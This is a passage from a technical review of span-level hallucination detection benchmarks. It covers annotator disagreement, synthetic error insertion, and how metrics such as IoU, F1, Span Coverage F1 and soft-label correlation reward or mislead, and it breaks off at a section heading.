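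When spans aren't nested, a majority vote can produce an annotation that no one made. For "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie", suppose that one annotator marks "gave birth", another marks both names, and a third marks "gave birth to Marie Curie". "Gave birth" and "Marie Curie" each get two of the three votes, so both become gold spans. This combination doesn't match either of the obvious corrections, changing the verb or swapping the names.

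Soft labels keep this variation, and some competitors tried to reproduce it. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, prompted a language model 12 times per answer, each time with a different expert role, and used the share of runs that marked a token as the probability that it was hallucinated. The UCSC team treated five detection systems as five annotators. Across the 14 languages, combining them improved the correlation with the soft labels by about 5 percent on average, but lowered the IoU with the hard labels by about as much. Some of the improvement may come from graded scores alone, since five votes allow more levels than a yes or no.

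### What the agreement figures measure

The agreement figures in the comparison above are not on one scale. Mu-SHROOM's organizers take all the characters that at least one annotator marked, and compute the average share of them that each annotator marked:

agreement = (total characters marked, summed over annotators) / (number of annotators × characters marked by anyone)

For the three annotators of the Curie sentence, Mu-SHROOM's formula gives (4 + 7 + 46) / (3 × 46), or 0.41. The usual IoU, computed for each pair and averaged, gives only 0.27. The difference is largest when the annotators' spans don't overlap. If three people mark three separate words of equal length, their average IoU is 0, but Mu-SHROOM's formula gives 0.33. With n annotators, the formula can't go below 1/n.

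The formula therefore gives lower values when there are more annotators, so the English figure of 0.49 understates how much the annotators agreed. The organizers checked this by drawing smaller groups of annotators from the English, Spanish and Chinese data. Group size explained part, but not all, of the low agreement in these languages.

Working conditions may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In most languages, the same three people annotated every answer after a briefing. The English and Chinese annotators came from large pools, annotated about 20 answers each and had no briefing. The Spanish annotators did have a briefing, yet agreement among the six who worked on the test set was only 0.51.

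Percentages have a different problem, which is that they include agreement by chance. Suppose that two people each mark 4 percent of an answer's words at random. They will agree on 0.96² + 0.04² of the words, or 92 percent, mostly because both left nearly everything unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who label at random have an expected kappa of zero. The FAVABench paper mentions kappa but reports its results as percentages, which leaves their meaning unclear. If 75.1 percent is plain agreement, and about half of the sentences contain errors, kappa would be only about 0.5. RAGTruth's 78.8 percent for spans is also hard to interpret, because "consistent" spans could be identical or merely overlapping.

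Detectors tend to do worse on answers where annotators disagree, but many of their failures are on answers where annotators agree. For each language, Mu-SHROOM correlated annotators' agreement on an answer with detectors' IoU on it. The correlations ranged from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese, with English at 0.26.

### Whether there is an error, and how far it extends

Two annotators can disagree about whether a text contains an error, or they can agree about the error and mark different words. Most agreement figures for spans mix the two, as a few pairs of annotations of the Curie sentence show:

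| First annotator | Second annotator | What they disagree about | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1913" | "in 1913" | extent | 0.57 |
| "1913" | the whole claim | extent | 0.09 |
| "1913" | nothing | whether there is an error | 0 |
| "1913" | "polonium" | which fact is wrong | 0 |

The second pair agree that the year is wrong, but their score is almost as low as if one of them had missed the error. An average IoU of 0.4 could mean that all the annotators found every error but drew the boundaries differently, or that they often disagreed about the facts.

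Annotators often disagree about whether an output contains an error, even when they don't have to mark a span. For Mu-SHROOM's predecessor, which Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, five people judged each of 4,000 short outputs, answering yes or no to whether it contained only information that the reference supports. They were split on 29 to 32 percent of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" covers anything that people smoke or only tobacco.

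Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason annotators disagree. The organizers reviewed 200 judgments by ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one. But each item had only five annotators, so some disagreements may just reflect who was chosen.

The choice of evidence causes further disputes. RAGTruth counts information as hallucinated if it is missing from the source, even if it may be true, such as the name of a local police officer. These spans have an extra label so that users who care about factuality can leave them out. Another label covers empty fields in business data. If the record has no value for outdoor seating and the answer says the business has no outdoor seating, RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination, but a reader could reasonably take the empty field to mean "no".

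Definitions can also be inconsistent. Mu-SHROOM's guidelines first define a hallucination as content that the reference does not support, then restate this as an answer being "more specific than it should be". Liu and Chen object that these are different faults. An answer can be too specific and still be entirely true, and people will disagree about how much detail is appropriate. Liu and Chen also found answers in the Chinese data that had broken down into near-gibberish, with stray percentages after film titles. Annotators marked symbols such as "%" as hallucinated inconsistently, and it is hard to say what a correct annotation of such text would be.

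Their example of a dispute about extent is much simpler. An answer says that an athlete won a silver medal, but the medal was gold. One annotator might mark "silver" and another "a silver medal", even though they agree on the facts.

The pattern of soft labels across a sentence can help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. In the example with three conventions, the soft label is 1.00 on "1913" and falls in steps to the left, so all the annotators found the error and disagree only about its extent. If one annotator marks "1913" and the other two mark nothing, the label is 0.33 on the year and zero everywhere else. A single value of 0.33 could come from either kind of disagreement. A clearer rule about boundaries would help when annotators disagree about extent, but when they disagree about whether there is an error, they need better evidence or a decision about what counts as support.

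### Do detectors beat people?

For *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, team members annotated the 50 answers in the English validation set by hand and compared their spans with the official hard labels. Their average IoU was 0.43, with individual scores from 0.37 to 0.48, while the team's best system scored 0.57. The paper reports that even the best annotator did significantly worse than all of the team's systems, and concludes that a prompted model with good evidence can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy".

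The second statement doesn't fit the paper's other results. On the same 50 answers, the best annotator scored higher than the pipeline that checked facts against a knowledge graph, which scored 0.22 or 0.23, and higher than direct extraction with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.45 and 0.47. The best systems still scored well above the best annotator.

This doesn't necessarily make them better than people. The team suggests that the human scores were low because its annotators didn't have the exact reference pages that the official annotators used and may have followed different guidelines.

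The first reason is plausible. Retrieved evidence raised the IoU of the team's direct extraction with GPT-4o-mini by 0.14 on these answers, as much as the gap between the average annotator and the best system. Missing pages may hurt people less than they hurt a small model, but the effect could easily be big enough to matter.

Different guidelines could have a similar effect. Suppose an annotator finds every error but always includes the preposition, marking "in 1913" where the official label is "1913". The IoU is then only 4/7, or 0.57.

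The systems had an advantage over the human annotators. The extraction prompt asked for spans "as short as possible", which is close to the official rule. The version that scored 0.57 also used a prompt that the team had tuned automatically to increase IoU with the official labels, using separate answers for tuning and testing. This tuning could fit the prompt to the official annotators' habits, while the human annotators had no such training.

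A fairer test would score each official annotator against the majority of the others, who had the same pages and instructions. The official agreement on these answers, 0.45, is calculated with Mu-SHROOM's own formula, so it isn't comparable with an IoU of 0.43. Higher human agreement is possible. On PsiloQA's short English answers, three people had an average IoU of 0.77 with one another.

The experiment shows that a system can match Mu-SHROOM's labels more closely than people who lacked the official reference pages. It doesn't show that the system is better at finding errors, because the scores don't separate errors the annotators missed from errors they found but marked differently.

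**The MaxIoU remedy.** The team's response was a new measure, MaxIoU. It compares a prediction A with each annotator's spans B₁, B₂ and so on, and keeps the best result:

MaxIoU = the largest value of |A ∩ Bᵢ| / |A ∪ Bᵢ| over all annotators i

The three annotations of the Curie sentence give a hard label of "in 1913". A system that marks "1913" has an ordinary IoU of 0.57, and one that marks the whole claim has 0.15. Both have a MaxIoU of 1 because each matches one annotator exactly, which seems right if all three conventions are acceptable.

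MaxIoU is too generous in other cases. A prediction can score well by matching a single eccentric annotator, and adding annotators makes it more likely that there is one. If one annotator missed the error and marked nothing, a system that also marks nothing can get a perfect score. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, which Mu-SHROOM's rule for IoU would count as 1.) MaxIoU was meant to allow for differences in extent, but it can also reward missed errors. One could avoid this by first deciding by majority vote whether the text contains an error, and then comparing the prediction only with annotators who marked it.

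GPT-4o had an ordinary IoU of 0.60 on the English test set whether the team tuned its prompt for MaxIoU or for IoU directly. The paper doesn't report its annotators' MaxIoU scores, which would have helped show how much of their low overlap was due to boundaries.

### Inserting errors into correct text

If a program puts the error into the text, nobody has to look for it. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, used this method for a benchmark that appeared in July 2026, with 74,285 new examples. It covers computer code, the output of developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. About half of the examples contain errors. The procedure has four steps:

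1. Start with a correct answer. For code, this is a real fix from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in public software projects. For most of the other material, a language model writes an answer from the evidence.
2. Have a model propose a small change, as a pair of strings: the original text and a false replacement.
3. Check that the original string occurs exactly once in the answer, and replace it.
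4. Record where the replacement starts and ends.

For a correct version of the Curie sentence, the pair could be "1911" and "1913". The original starts at character 43 and the replacement has four characters, so the span is [43, 46]. In general, a replacement of length L that starts at position s has the span [s, s + L − 1]. If an earlier edit changed the text's length, the program shifts s by the difference. Because the program calculates the span, no one has to count characters or compare two versions of the text.

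The spans can be very narrow. In the line of code `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only the invented name `set_active_device` is labeled. The program rejects a proposed edit if it changes nothing, covers too much of the answer or uses a supposedly invented name that already appears in the evidence. It also rejects edits that contain giveaway words such as "incorrect", which a detector could learn to spot without checking any facts. Only about half of the attempts on code pass these checks.

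A program recorded the exact position of every replacement, but a replacement can be wider than the error. If the model had proposed replacing "in 1911" with "in 1913", the recorded span would be [40, 46], three characters longer than the error. The prompt requires the smallest possible replacement, which models don't always give. Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 test examples for code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging possible problems and the researchers making the final decisions. They tightened 235 boundaries, about one in eight of the roughly 2,000 spans, and dropped 23 invalid spans.

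They didn't review the training data or the other test sets this way, so those probably contain some wide spans as well. The labels are still likely to be more consistent than human ones, because the same procedure, with one rule about length, produced every span.

Inserted errors are less realistic than the errors models make on their own, as FAVA's synthetic training data shows. FAVA inserts six types of error in nearly equal numbers, about 15 percent each. In the real answers annotated for FAVABench, wrong entities made up 48 percent of the errors, and wrong relations were under 5 percent for both ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. The number of errors is also artificial. FAVA's Wikipedia passages have 3.1 inserted errors on average, and Kovács and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to estimate how often models hallucinate.

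Inserted errors may also be easier to find. Kovács and colleagues trained one detector on all their sources, including RAGTruth and PsiloQA. Its character-level F1 was 0.87 on software documentation and 0.82 on Wikipedia pages, where the errors were inserted. On natural errors, it was 0.73 on PsiloQA, which GPT-4o labeled, and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which humans labeled. This order could arise because consistent labels are easier to learn, but the texts also differ in other ways, and the detector scored only 0.60 on code, where the errors were also inserted. An experiment with human and automatic labels for the same answers would separate the effect of the labels from the difficulty of the texts.

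### When a whole conclusion is wrong

Some real errors have no specific location in the text, unlike inserted errors, which have one by design. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in *MedHal-Loc*, while building a test of whether medical hallucination detectors mark the right words. They had three language models mark the erroneous spans in 40 hallucinated answers from an existing medical dataset. The models agreed closely, with an average pairwise F1 of 0.87. If that F1 measures overlapping text, it corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.77, about the same as for PsiloQA's human annotators. The models also agreed on the types of error, with a kappa of 0.88.

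A medical expert then checked 18 of the marked spans and accepted one fully and another in part. Chen and colleagues explain that most of the answers reversed the source's whole conclusion. One answer about knee implants says that the design of the shin component has no significant effect on alignment and that the thigh component is decisive. The source concluded the opposite, so replacing a single word would not correct the answer.

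Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a source concludes that radium mattered more than polonium to the prize committee, and an answer reads "Polonium mattered more than radium". Three models might all mark "more", because changing it to "less" is the shortest repair. An expert could still reject that span, because the error could just as well be marked on the two names, and a reader who sees only "more" highlighted may not realize that the whole conclusion is backwards. Language models share much of their training data, so the three may agree because of a shared bias. High agreement shows that annotations are repeatable, but a gold standard also needs them to be correct.

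The expert's verdict is also limited because it comes from one person and covers only 18 spans. If those were a random sample, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 27 percent, which is still low. A second expert might have been more lenient, and the paper doesn't report what the first would have marked instead. It does report that annotators disagree about which clause to mark in the knee example, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.87 unless that example was unusual. The evidence is enough to distrust the models' spans, but not to conclude that no careful person could mark these answers consistently.

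Chen and colleagues chose not to use the 40 answers as a gold standard. Their main test uses 300 medical statements, each with one inserted error. They treat it as a minimum requirement because a detector that can't locate a clean, isolated error is unlikely to locate a messy one. The test is lenient because a detector passes if the piece of text it rates most suspicious shares one content word with the error. Detectors that flag whole sentences pass easily, so the researchers compare each detector with a random choice among its own pieces.

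| Detector | Piece of text | Correct | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers compared for consistency | sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| Comparison with the evidence | clause | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| FAVA | span | 55.3% | about 18.8% |
| Knowledge graph | extracted fact | 39.3% | 36.0% |

The knowledge-graph detector was no better than chance at locating errors, within the margin of error. For 41 percent of the statements, none of the facts it extracted contained any of the wrong words, so it could not mark the error. Yet it ranked second of five detectors at judging whether a text contained any hallucination.

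The test leaves out reversed conclusions, so none of these figures apply to them. For those, an annotator could mark the whole claim and attach the source's actual conclusion. This would help a reader more than highlighting only the word "more", but it wouldn't identify the smallest wrong phrase.

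## Scoring predicted spans: precision, recall and overlap

A detector that marks "in 1913" when the gold span is "1913" has found the error but included three extra characters. This prediction can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Some measures count the characters or tokens that the prediction shares with the gold annotation, and others count whole spans as right or wrong.

### Counting characters and tokens

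Let A be the set of characters that the detector marks, and G the set of characters in the gold spans. A ∩ G contains the characters in both sets, A ∪ G those in either, and vertical bars give the number of characters in a set. Then

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|)

IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

If the gold span is "1913" and the predicted span is "in 1913", four of the seven predicted characters (counting the space) are correct. Precision is 4/7, or 0.57, recall is 1, F1 is 0.73 and IoU is 0.57. Marking the whole claim also gives a recall of 1, but only 4 of the 46 marked characters are correct, so precision and IoU fall to 0.09 and F1 to 0.16.

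On a single text, F1 and IoU always rank two predictions in the same order, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1). But an F1 of 0.60 corresponds to an IoU of 0.43, so comparing one paper's F1 with another's IoU can mislead readers.

Plain accuracy, the share of all characters with the right label, is much less useful. A detector that marks nothing in the Curie sentence still labels 78 of its 82 characters correctly, or 95 percent. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Munakata and colleagues (2025) tested models on one-sentence descriptions of videos. Without special training, VideoLLaMA3 found only 1.6 percent of the hallucinated tokens but had an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Training raised its recall to 34.3 percent, while accuracy rose by only about four points.

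For their summary figure, Nakada and colleagues use F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The trained model's precision of 0.686 raises its F0.5 to 0.572, whereas its F1 would be 0.457. F0.5 suits users who mind false alarms more than missed errors, but comparing it with F1 scores from other work makes a cautious detector look better than it should.

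These formulas also work with tokens instead of characters, but the scores then depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. If every word is one token, "in 1913" has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. If the tokenizer splits the year into "19" and "13", the same span has a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80.

Token-level scoring can also miss boundary errors. Huang and Lane label a token as hallucinated if any part of it overlaps a span. If tokens are whole words, a detector that marks only "13" when the hallucinated span is "1913" would get a perfect score, although its character-level IoU is 0.5.

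### Counting whole spans

Character counts give long errors more weight than short ones. Suppose a biography contains a wrong four-digit year and the invented sentence "Curie also composed two operas", which has 30 characters. A detector that marks only the invented sentence has a character recall of 30/34, or 0.88, although it misses one of the two errors.

Exact-match F1 treats each span as one item. A predicted span counts as correct only if both its boundaries equal those of a gold span:

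exact precision = predicted spans identical to a gold span / all predicted spans

exact recall = gold spans identical to a predicted span / all gold spans

Exact F1 is the harmonic mean of exact precision and recall. It is 0 for a prediction of "in 1913" or the whole claim, the same as for "polonium" or no prediction.

At the opposite extreme is any-overlap F1, where precision is the share of predicted spans that overlap some gold span, and recall is the share of gold spans that overlap some predicted span. Predicting either "in 1913" or the whole claim scores 1, as does marking an entire biography as a single span, provided it contains at least one error.

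"Strict" and "partial" matching come from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and the like in a text. Nakada and colleagues used both rules and counted an overlap of one token as a partial match. Their trained model scored 30.1 percent with strict matching and 45.6 percent with partial matching. If the two percentages have the same denominator, about a third of the spans that overlapped an error had a wrong boundary. The difference between strict and partial scores is probably the simplest measure of boundary errors, and it requires no new annotation.

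CH-Wang and colleagues considered exact matching too severe because their own annotators often disagreed about boundaries, so they give partial credit for overlap. They also weight spans equally so that long ones don't dominate. Their recall is the fraction of each gold span's tokens that the detector marked, averaged over the gold spans. Their precision is the fraction of each predicted span's tokens that are in a gold span, averaged over the predicted spans. In the biography with the invented operas, the detector that missed the year has a recall of 0.5, because it marked all of one gold span and none of the other.

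Any measure that counts spans needs a rule for predictions that cover several errors. Suppose the Curie sentence ended in "polonium and helium", so that "1913" and "helium" were both wrong, and a detector marked everything from "1913" to the end as one span of 40 characters. Any-overlap F1 is 1 because the predicted span overlaps both errors. If each predicted span can match only one gold span, recall drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Character F1 is 0.40 because 30 of the 40 marked characters are correct text.

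Belikova and Rykov adapted two measures that handle such cases from research on finding text in images. DetEval-1D accepts a match if the prediction covers at least 80 percent of the gold span and at least 40 percent of the prediction is inside the gold span. When one span corresponds to several, it gives a credit of 0.8 for each instead of 1. CLEval-1D counts covered characters and subtracts one for each extra span in a match, so a split or a merge lowers the score very little.

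### Staying inside the gold span

Belikova and Rykov also propose a new measure, Span Coverage F1. It suits annotations that mark a region where the error lies, without claiming that every word in the region is wrong. A predicted span is correct if it lies entirely inside a gold span:

coverage precision = predicted spans that lie inside some gold span / all predicted spans

coverage recall = gold spans that contain at least one predicted span / all gold spans

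Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector that marks only "1913" gets full credit if the gold span is the whole claim, but one that marks "in 1913" gets no credit if the gold span is "1913".

Huang and Lane's sentence-level score is much coarser. They count a sentence as hallucinated if any span overlaps it, then compute F1 over sentences. This lets them compare span detectors with systems that only judge sentences.

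The table applies all of these measures to the Curie sentence. The last column takes the gold span and prediction from the column before the whole-claim column and swaps them.

| Measure | Question it answers | Gold "1913", predicted "in 1913" | Gold "1913", predicted whole claim | Gold "in 1913", predicted "1913" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character precision | How much of the marked text is wrong? | 0.57 | 0.09 | 1 |
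| Character recall | How much of the wrong text is marked? | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Character F1 | How good is the balance of precision and recall? | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| IoU | How much of the text marked by either is marked by both? | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Exact-match F1 | How many spans have both boundaries right? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-overlap F1 | How many errors did the detector touch? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
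| Span Coverage F1 | Do the predictions stay inside the gold spans? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence-level F1 | Did the detector pick the right sentences? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Character F1, IoU, exact match, any-overlap and sentence-level F1 are symmetric, so swapping the prediction and reference doesn't change them. The swap exchanges the values of precision and recall. It can change Span Coverage F1 from 0 to 1, because that metric gives credit for a predicted span that is too narrow but not for one that is too wide.

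DetEval-1D does the opposite. It accepts a prediction of "in 1913" when the gold span is "1913", because the prediction covers the whole gold span and 57 percent of the prediction is correct. It rejects a prediction of "1913" when the gold span is "in 1913", because the prediction covers less than 80 percent of the gold span. On a dataset whose annotators include prepositions, a detector that always marks the smallest phrase would therefore score very well under the other measure but poorly under DetEval-1D.

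Sentence-level F1 would still be 1 if the detector had marked the correct word "polonium" instead, so it can't distinguish a misplaced boundary from a mistake about which fact is wrong.

### Scoring annotators as if they were detectors

Belikova and Rykov tested how much these choices matter with real disagreements between annotators. They used the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, which keeps every annotator's spans. It has 154 texts and 1,665 sets of spans, an average of nearly 11 annotators per text.

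They first compared annotators in pairs. In 6,280 pairs, both people had marked something but their marks differed. Of these, 1,403 (22.3 percent) were nested, meaning that both people had marked the same number of spans and one person's spans lay within the other's, as with "1913" and "in 1913". The remaining pairs, more than three quarters, differed in some other way.

They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector, scored that person's spans against those of the other annotators of the same text, and averaged the scores. They used two references. The majority reference keeps the characters that more than half of the others marked. The union keeps every character that at least one marked, so it is usually wider.

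| Measure | Against the majority | Against the union | Nested cases | Partial overlaps | One character per gold span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
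| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

An annotator who followed the official guidelines has an exact-match score of only 0.288 against the consensus of other annotators who followed the same guidelines. A detector with that score on this dataset could be placing its boundaries as well as a typical annotator.

The annotators' IoU of 0.561 also provides the comparison missing from the UCSC team's claim of better-than-human accuracy. The team's GPT-4o detector scored 0.60 on the same test set, only about 0.04 higher than the official annotators. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each annotator was scored against the majority vote of the others, but they suggest that the detector matches the consensus about as well as a single annotator does.

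Widening the reference from the majority to the union lowers every score except Span Coverage F1, which rises from 0.410 to 0.750. Much of this rise follows from the definition, because the union includes everything that any other annotator marked, and one person's spans often fit inside it. Belikova and Rykov point out that the perfect score on the 376 nested cases also follows from the definition. The score of 0.347 on partial overlaps, where a person's spans extend beyond the reference, is more informative. Span Coverage F1 allows for only one kind of boundary disagreement, where a person's spans fit inside the reference. Against the majority, it scores human annotators lower than character F1 does.

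The last column of the table shows a stress test in which Belikova and Rykov scored an artificial detector that marks a single character inside each gold span. It covers 3.1 percent of the gold characters on average and has an IoU of 0.031, but its Span Coverage F1 is 1.000. In the Curie sentence, marking only the "3" in "1913" would be enough for a perfect Span Coverage score.

A detector can exploit Span Coverage F1 by marking a single character inside each error, but this is harder than it looks because the detector still has to locate the errors. Any-overlap F1 can be exploited without locating any errors, by marking the entire text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU, which would expose single-character predictions.

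### Correlation with soft labels

Every measure so far compares a prediction with one fixed set of gold characters. The organizers of Mu-SHROOM thought this too simple for data on which annotators disagree, so *SemEval-2025 Task 3* pairs IoU with a correlation. The detector gives every character a probability of being hallucinated, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation between these probabilities and the soft labels, the shares of annotators who marked each character. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

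ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of the detector's ranks × standard deviation of the annotators' ranks)

The soft labels from the previous section's three annotators are 1.00 on the year, 0.67 on "in", 0.33 on the rest of the claim and 0 elsewhere. The table scores three detectors against these labels. Each detector gives probability 1 to the characters it marks and 0 to all others.

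| Prediction | IoU with the majority ("in 1913") | IoU with everything anyone marked | Correlation with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1913" | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| "in 1913" | 1 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| whole claim | 0.15 | 1 | 0.96 |

The correlation strongly favours the widest span, even though two of the three annotators left most of it unmarked. Spearman's formula uses only the order of the values. The 39 characters with a soft label of 0.33 rank above the 36 unmarked ones, and these groups are so large that a detector gains more by separating them than by identifying the seven top-ranked characters.

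Adding annotators wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose twelve people annotate the sentence: six mark "1913", five mark "in 1913" and one marks the whole claim. The soft labels become 1.00, 0.50 and 0.08, but their order is unchanged, so all three correlations stay the same. The majority label is now "1913". A detector that marks only "1913" has an IoU of 1 and a correlation of 0.42, while one that marks the whole claim has an IoU of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.96.

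The middle column of the table uses the scoring rule from SHROOM-Visions, a similar competition on answers about photographs that the organizers ran in 2026. Both competitions call their measure IoU, but according to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), SHROOM-Visions counts a character as gold if any annotator marked it, while Mu-SHROOM required a majority. This change moves the whole claim from last place to first. The new rule also treats every predicted probability above zero as a mark, so a token classifier that gives each character at least a tiny probability would mark the whole answer unless its developers set low values to zero.

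The correlation tests whether the detector ranks characters by likelihood of hallucination in the same order as the annotators. Vázquez and colleagues describe it as rewarding well-calibrated confidence, but calibration also requires the probabilities to match the annotators' proportions, so that 0.67 corresponds to two thirds of them marking the character. A detector that outputs 0.03 for the year, 0.02 for "in" and 0.01 for the rest of the claim has a perfect rank correlation and badly calibrated probabilities.

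Correlation can be valuable when the marked spans are useless. The system in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a small encoder trained on 400 synthetic examples, had an IoU of 0.032 in English but a correlation of 0.422. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports an IoU of 0.0325 for marking nothing on the same test set, so the HausaNLP system did no better by IoU than a blank prediction. Since its probabilities carried some information, the most likely fault is the step that turned them into spans, and a different threshold might have helped.

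### Texts without errors

If a text has no gold span and the detector marks nothing, precision, recall and IoU are all zero divided by zero, so their values have to be set by convention. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, give the usual rule that IoU is 1 when the predicted and gold sets are both empty. This seems fair, since the detector was right. If the detector marks even one character of a text with no gold span, its IoU is 0, the same as if it had marked everything.

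Vázquez and colleagues write that texts with empty predictions "or" references get 1.0, but their results show that the scoring program requires both to be empty. If empty predictions were enough, a detector that never marks anything would have a perfect score, but the baseline that does this scores only 0.155 in English.

That baseline score equals the share of English test texts in which no annotator marked an error. When the final score is an average over texts, a detector that marks nothing scores the proportion of clean texts. If 80 percent of the texts are clean, it scores 0.80. A detector that reaches an F1 of 0.60 on the texts with errors and leaves 70 percent of the clean ones unmarked scores only 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.68, which is lower than the score for marking nothing.

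SHROOM-Visions has fewer clean texts than that, from 15.5 percent in English to 25.5 percent in Chinese. The best IoU was 0.486 in English and 0.534 in Chinese, so credit for blank predictions on clean texts could still make up as much as a third of the best English score and almost half of the best Chinese one. One participant, Srinivas Harish, submitted a paper about this, *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*, instead of a system. Another team's fine-tuned model got the same scores as the blank baseline in English, French and Chinese, presumably because it marked nothing.

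Detectors in the competition left texts unmarked more often than annotators did. They marked nothing in 30.7 to 46.0 percent of texts, depending on the language. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether a detector was right to mark nothing, and suggest a separate score for this.

Huang and Lane chose F1 for their benchmark partly because the large majority of sound words doesn't dominate it. That holds within a text, but they average F1 over texts and give credit for blank predictions, so the majority of sound texts can still dominate the average. The detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth shows how much the conventions can matter. Its F1 on RAGTruth's summaries was 0.386 in the character-level comparison above but 0.835 in Huang and Lane's benchmark. Counting tokens instead of characters is unlikely to double a score by itself.

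Reporting separate averages for clean and faulty texts solves most of the problem. Huang and Lane prompted Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to find errors, and its average F1 on clean texts was 0.13, rising to 0.67 when it reasoned first. A clean text scores 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 otherwise, so the model left 13 percent of clean texts unmarked without reasoning and 67 percent with it. Nakada and colleagues tested only on captions with at least one error. Their scores therefore include no credit for blank predictions, but they also don't measure how often the detector would flag a correct caption.

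A detector can score well by marking the whole text when errors are dense, because its IoU is then |G| divided by the length of the text, which is the share of the text that is wrong. Vemula and Krishnamurthy list this baseline for all 14 Mu-SHROOM languages. It scores 0.537 in Swedish, compared with the 0.35 in English mentioned earlier. Their own detector, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, scored only 0.397 in Swedish. But its correlation was 0.217, against 0.014 for marking everything, so it was still somewhat able to locate errors.

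Lee and Yu report that their method, REFIND, averages an IoU of 0.363 over nine languages, and conclude that it significantly outperforms two other detectors, which averaged 0.279 and 0.035. Based on Vemula and Krishnamurthy's figures, marking every character as hallucinated would average 0.344 over the same languages, about 0.02 below REFIND.

The design of REFIND may explain why the two are so close. For each token, it divides the log-probability that a model assigns with retrieved documents by the log-probability without them, and marks the token if the ratio reaches a threshold. The ratio is 1 when the documents make no difference, and Lee and Yu tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. REFIND therefore marks every token that the documents don't affect, and leaves a token unmarked only if the documents make it much more likely. It could easily mark most of the text. An IoU score alone doesn't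 reveal this, but precision and recall would, as would comparison with a baseline that marks every token.

### Averaging over texts

Most of the scores above are averages over texts, which give every text the same weight. The alternative is to pool all the characters in the test set and compute one precision and one recall. For example, one answer might have 4 gold characters, for the wrong year in the Curie sentence, and another might have 30, for the invented sentence about operas.

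| What the detector marks | F1 averaged over the two answers | F1 over pooled characters |
|---|---|---|
| only "1913" | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| only the invented sentence | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Pooling the counts across texts makes the result depend mostly on the longest errors. It also removes the credit for marking nothing in a clean text, because such a text then adds nothing to any of the counts. A detector that never marks anything has a pooled recall of 0.

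Belikova and Rykov computed their results both as averages over texts and with pooling. When averaged over texts, annotators' character IoU was much higher against the majority than against the union (0.561 and 0.462), but with pooling the two scores were almost the same (0.455 and 0.461).

Averaging over texts can also make F1 and IoU rank detectors differently, although they always agree on a single text. Suppose one detector marks the error in the first of two texts perfectly and misses the error in the second, while another has an IoU of 0.4 on both. The first detector averages 0.50 by either measure. The second averages 0.40 by IoU and 0.57 by F1, so it ranks below the first by IoU but above it by F1. Compared with IoU, F1 favors detectors that find most errors with loose boundaries over those that find fewer but mark them exactly. Huang and Lane's expectation that the two measures will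 rank detectors similarly is still reasonable as a rule of thumb.

An average also varies with the texts in the test set. Vázquez and colleagues estimated this variation by drawing 25,000 random resamples of the SHROOM-Visions test data. The best English detector's IoU had a 95 percent interval of 0.39 to 0.58, and its rank ranged from first to seventh. Differences of a few hundredths between detectors, which are common in this field, can therefore come from the choice of texts as well as the scoring rules.

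## Why detectors find the error but misplace its boundaries

A detector that marks "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" has caught the incorrect year, but its span starts 42 characters too early. Huang and Lane conclude from SHAM-Bench that in many apparent failures, the span detector finds the error but marks different boundaries from the annotators. Their results make that plausible but don't show how common such boundary errors are. In at least one other test, boundaries were the smaller problem.

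### How often the boundary is the problem

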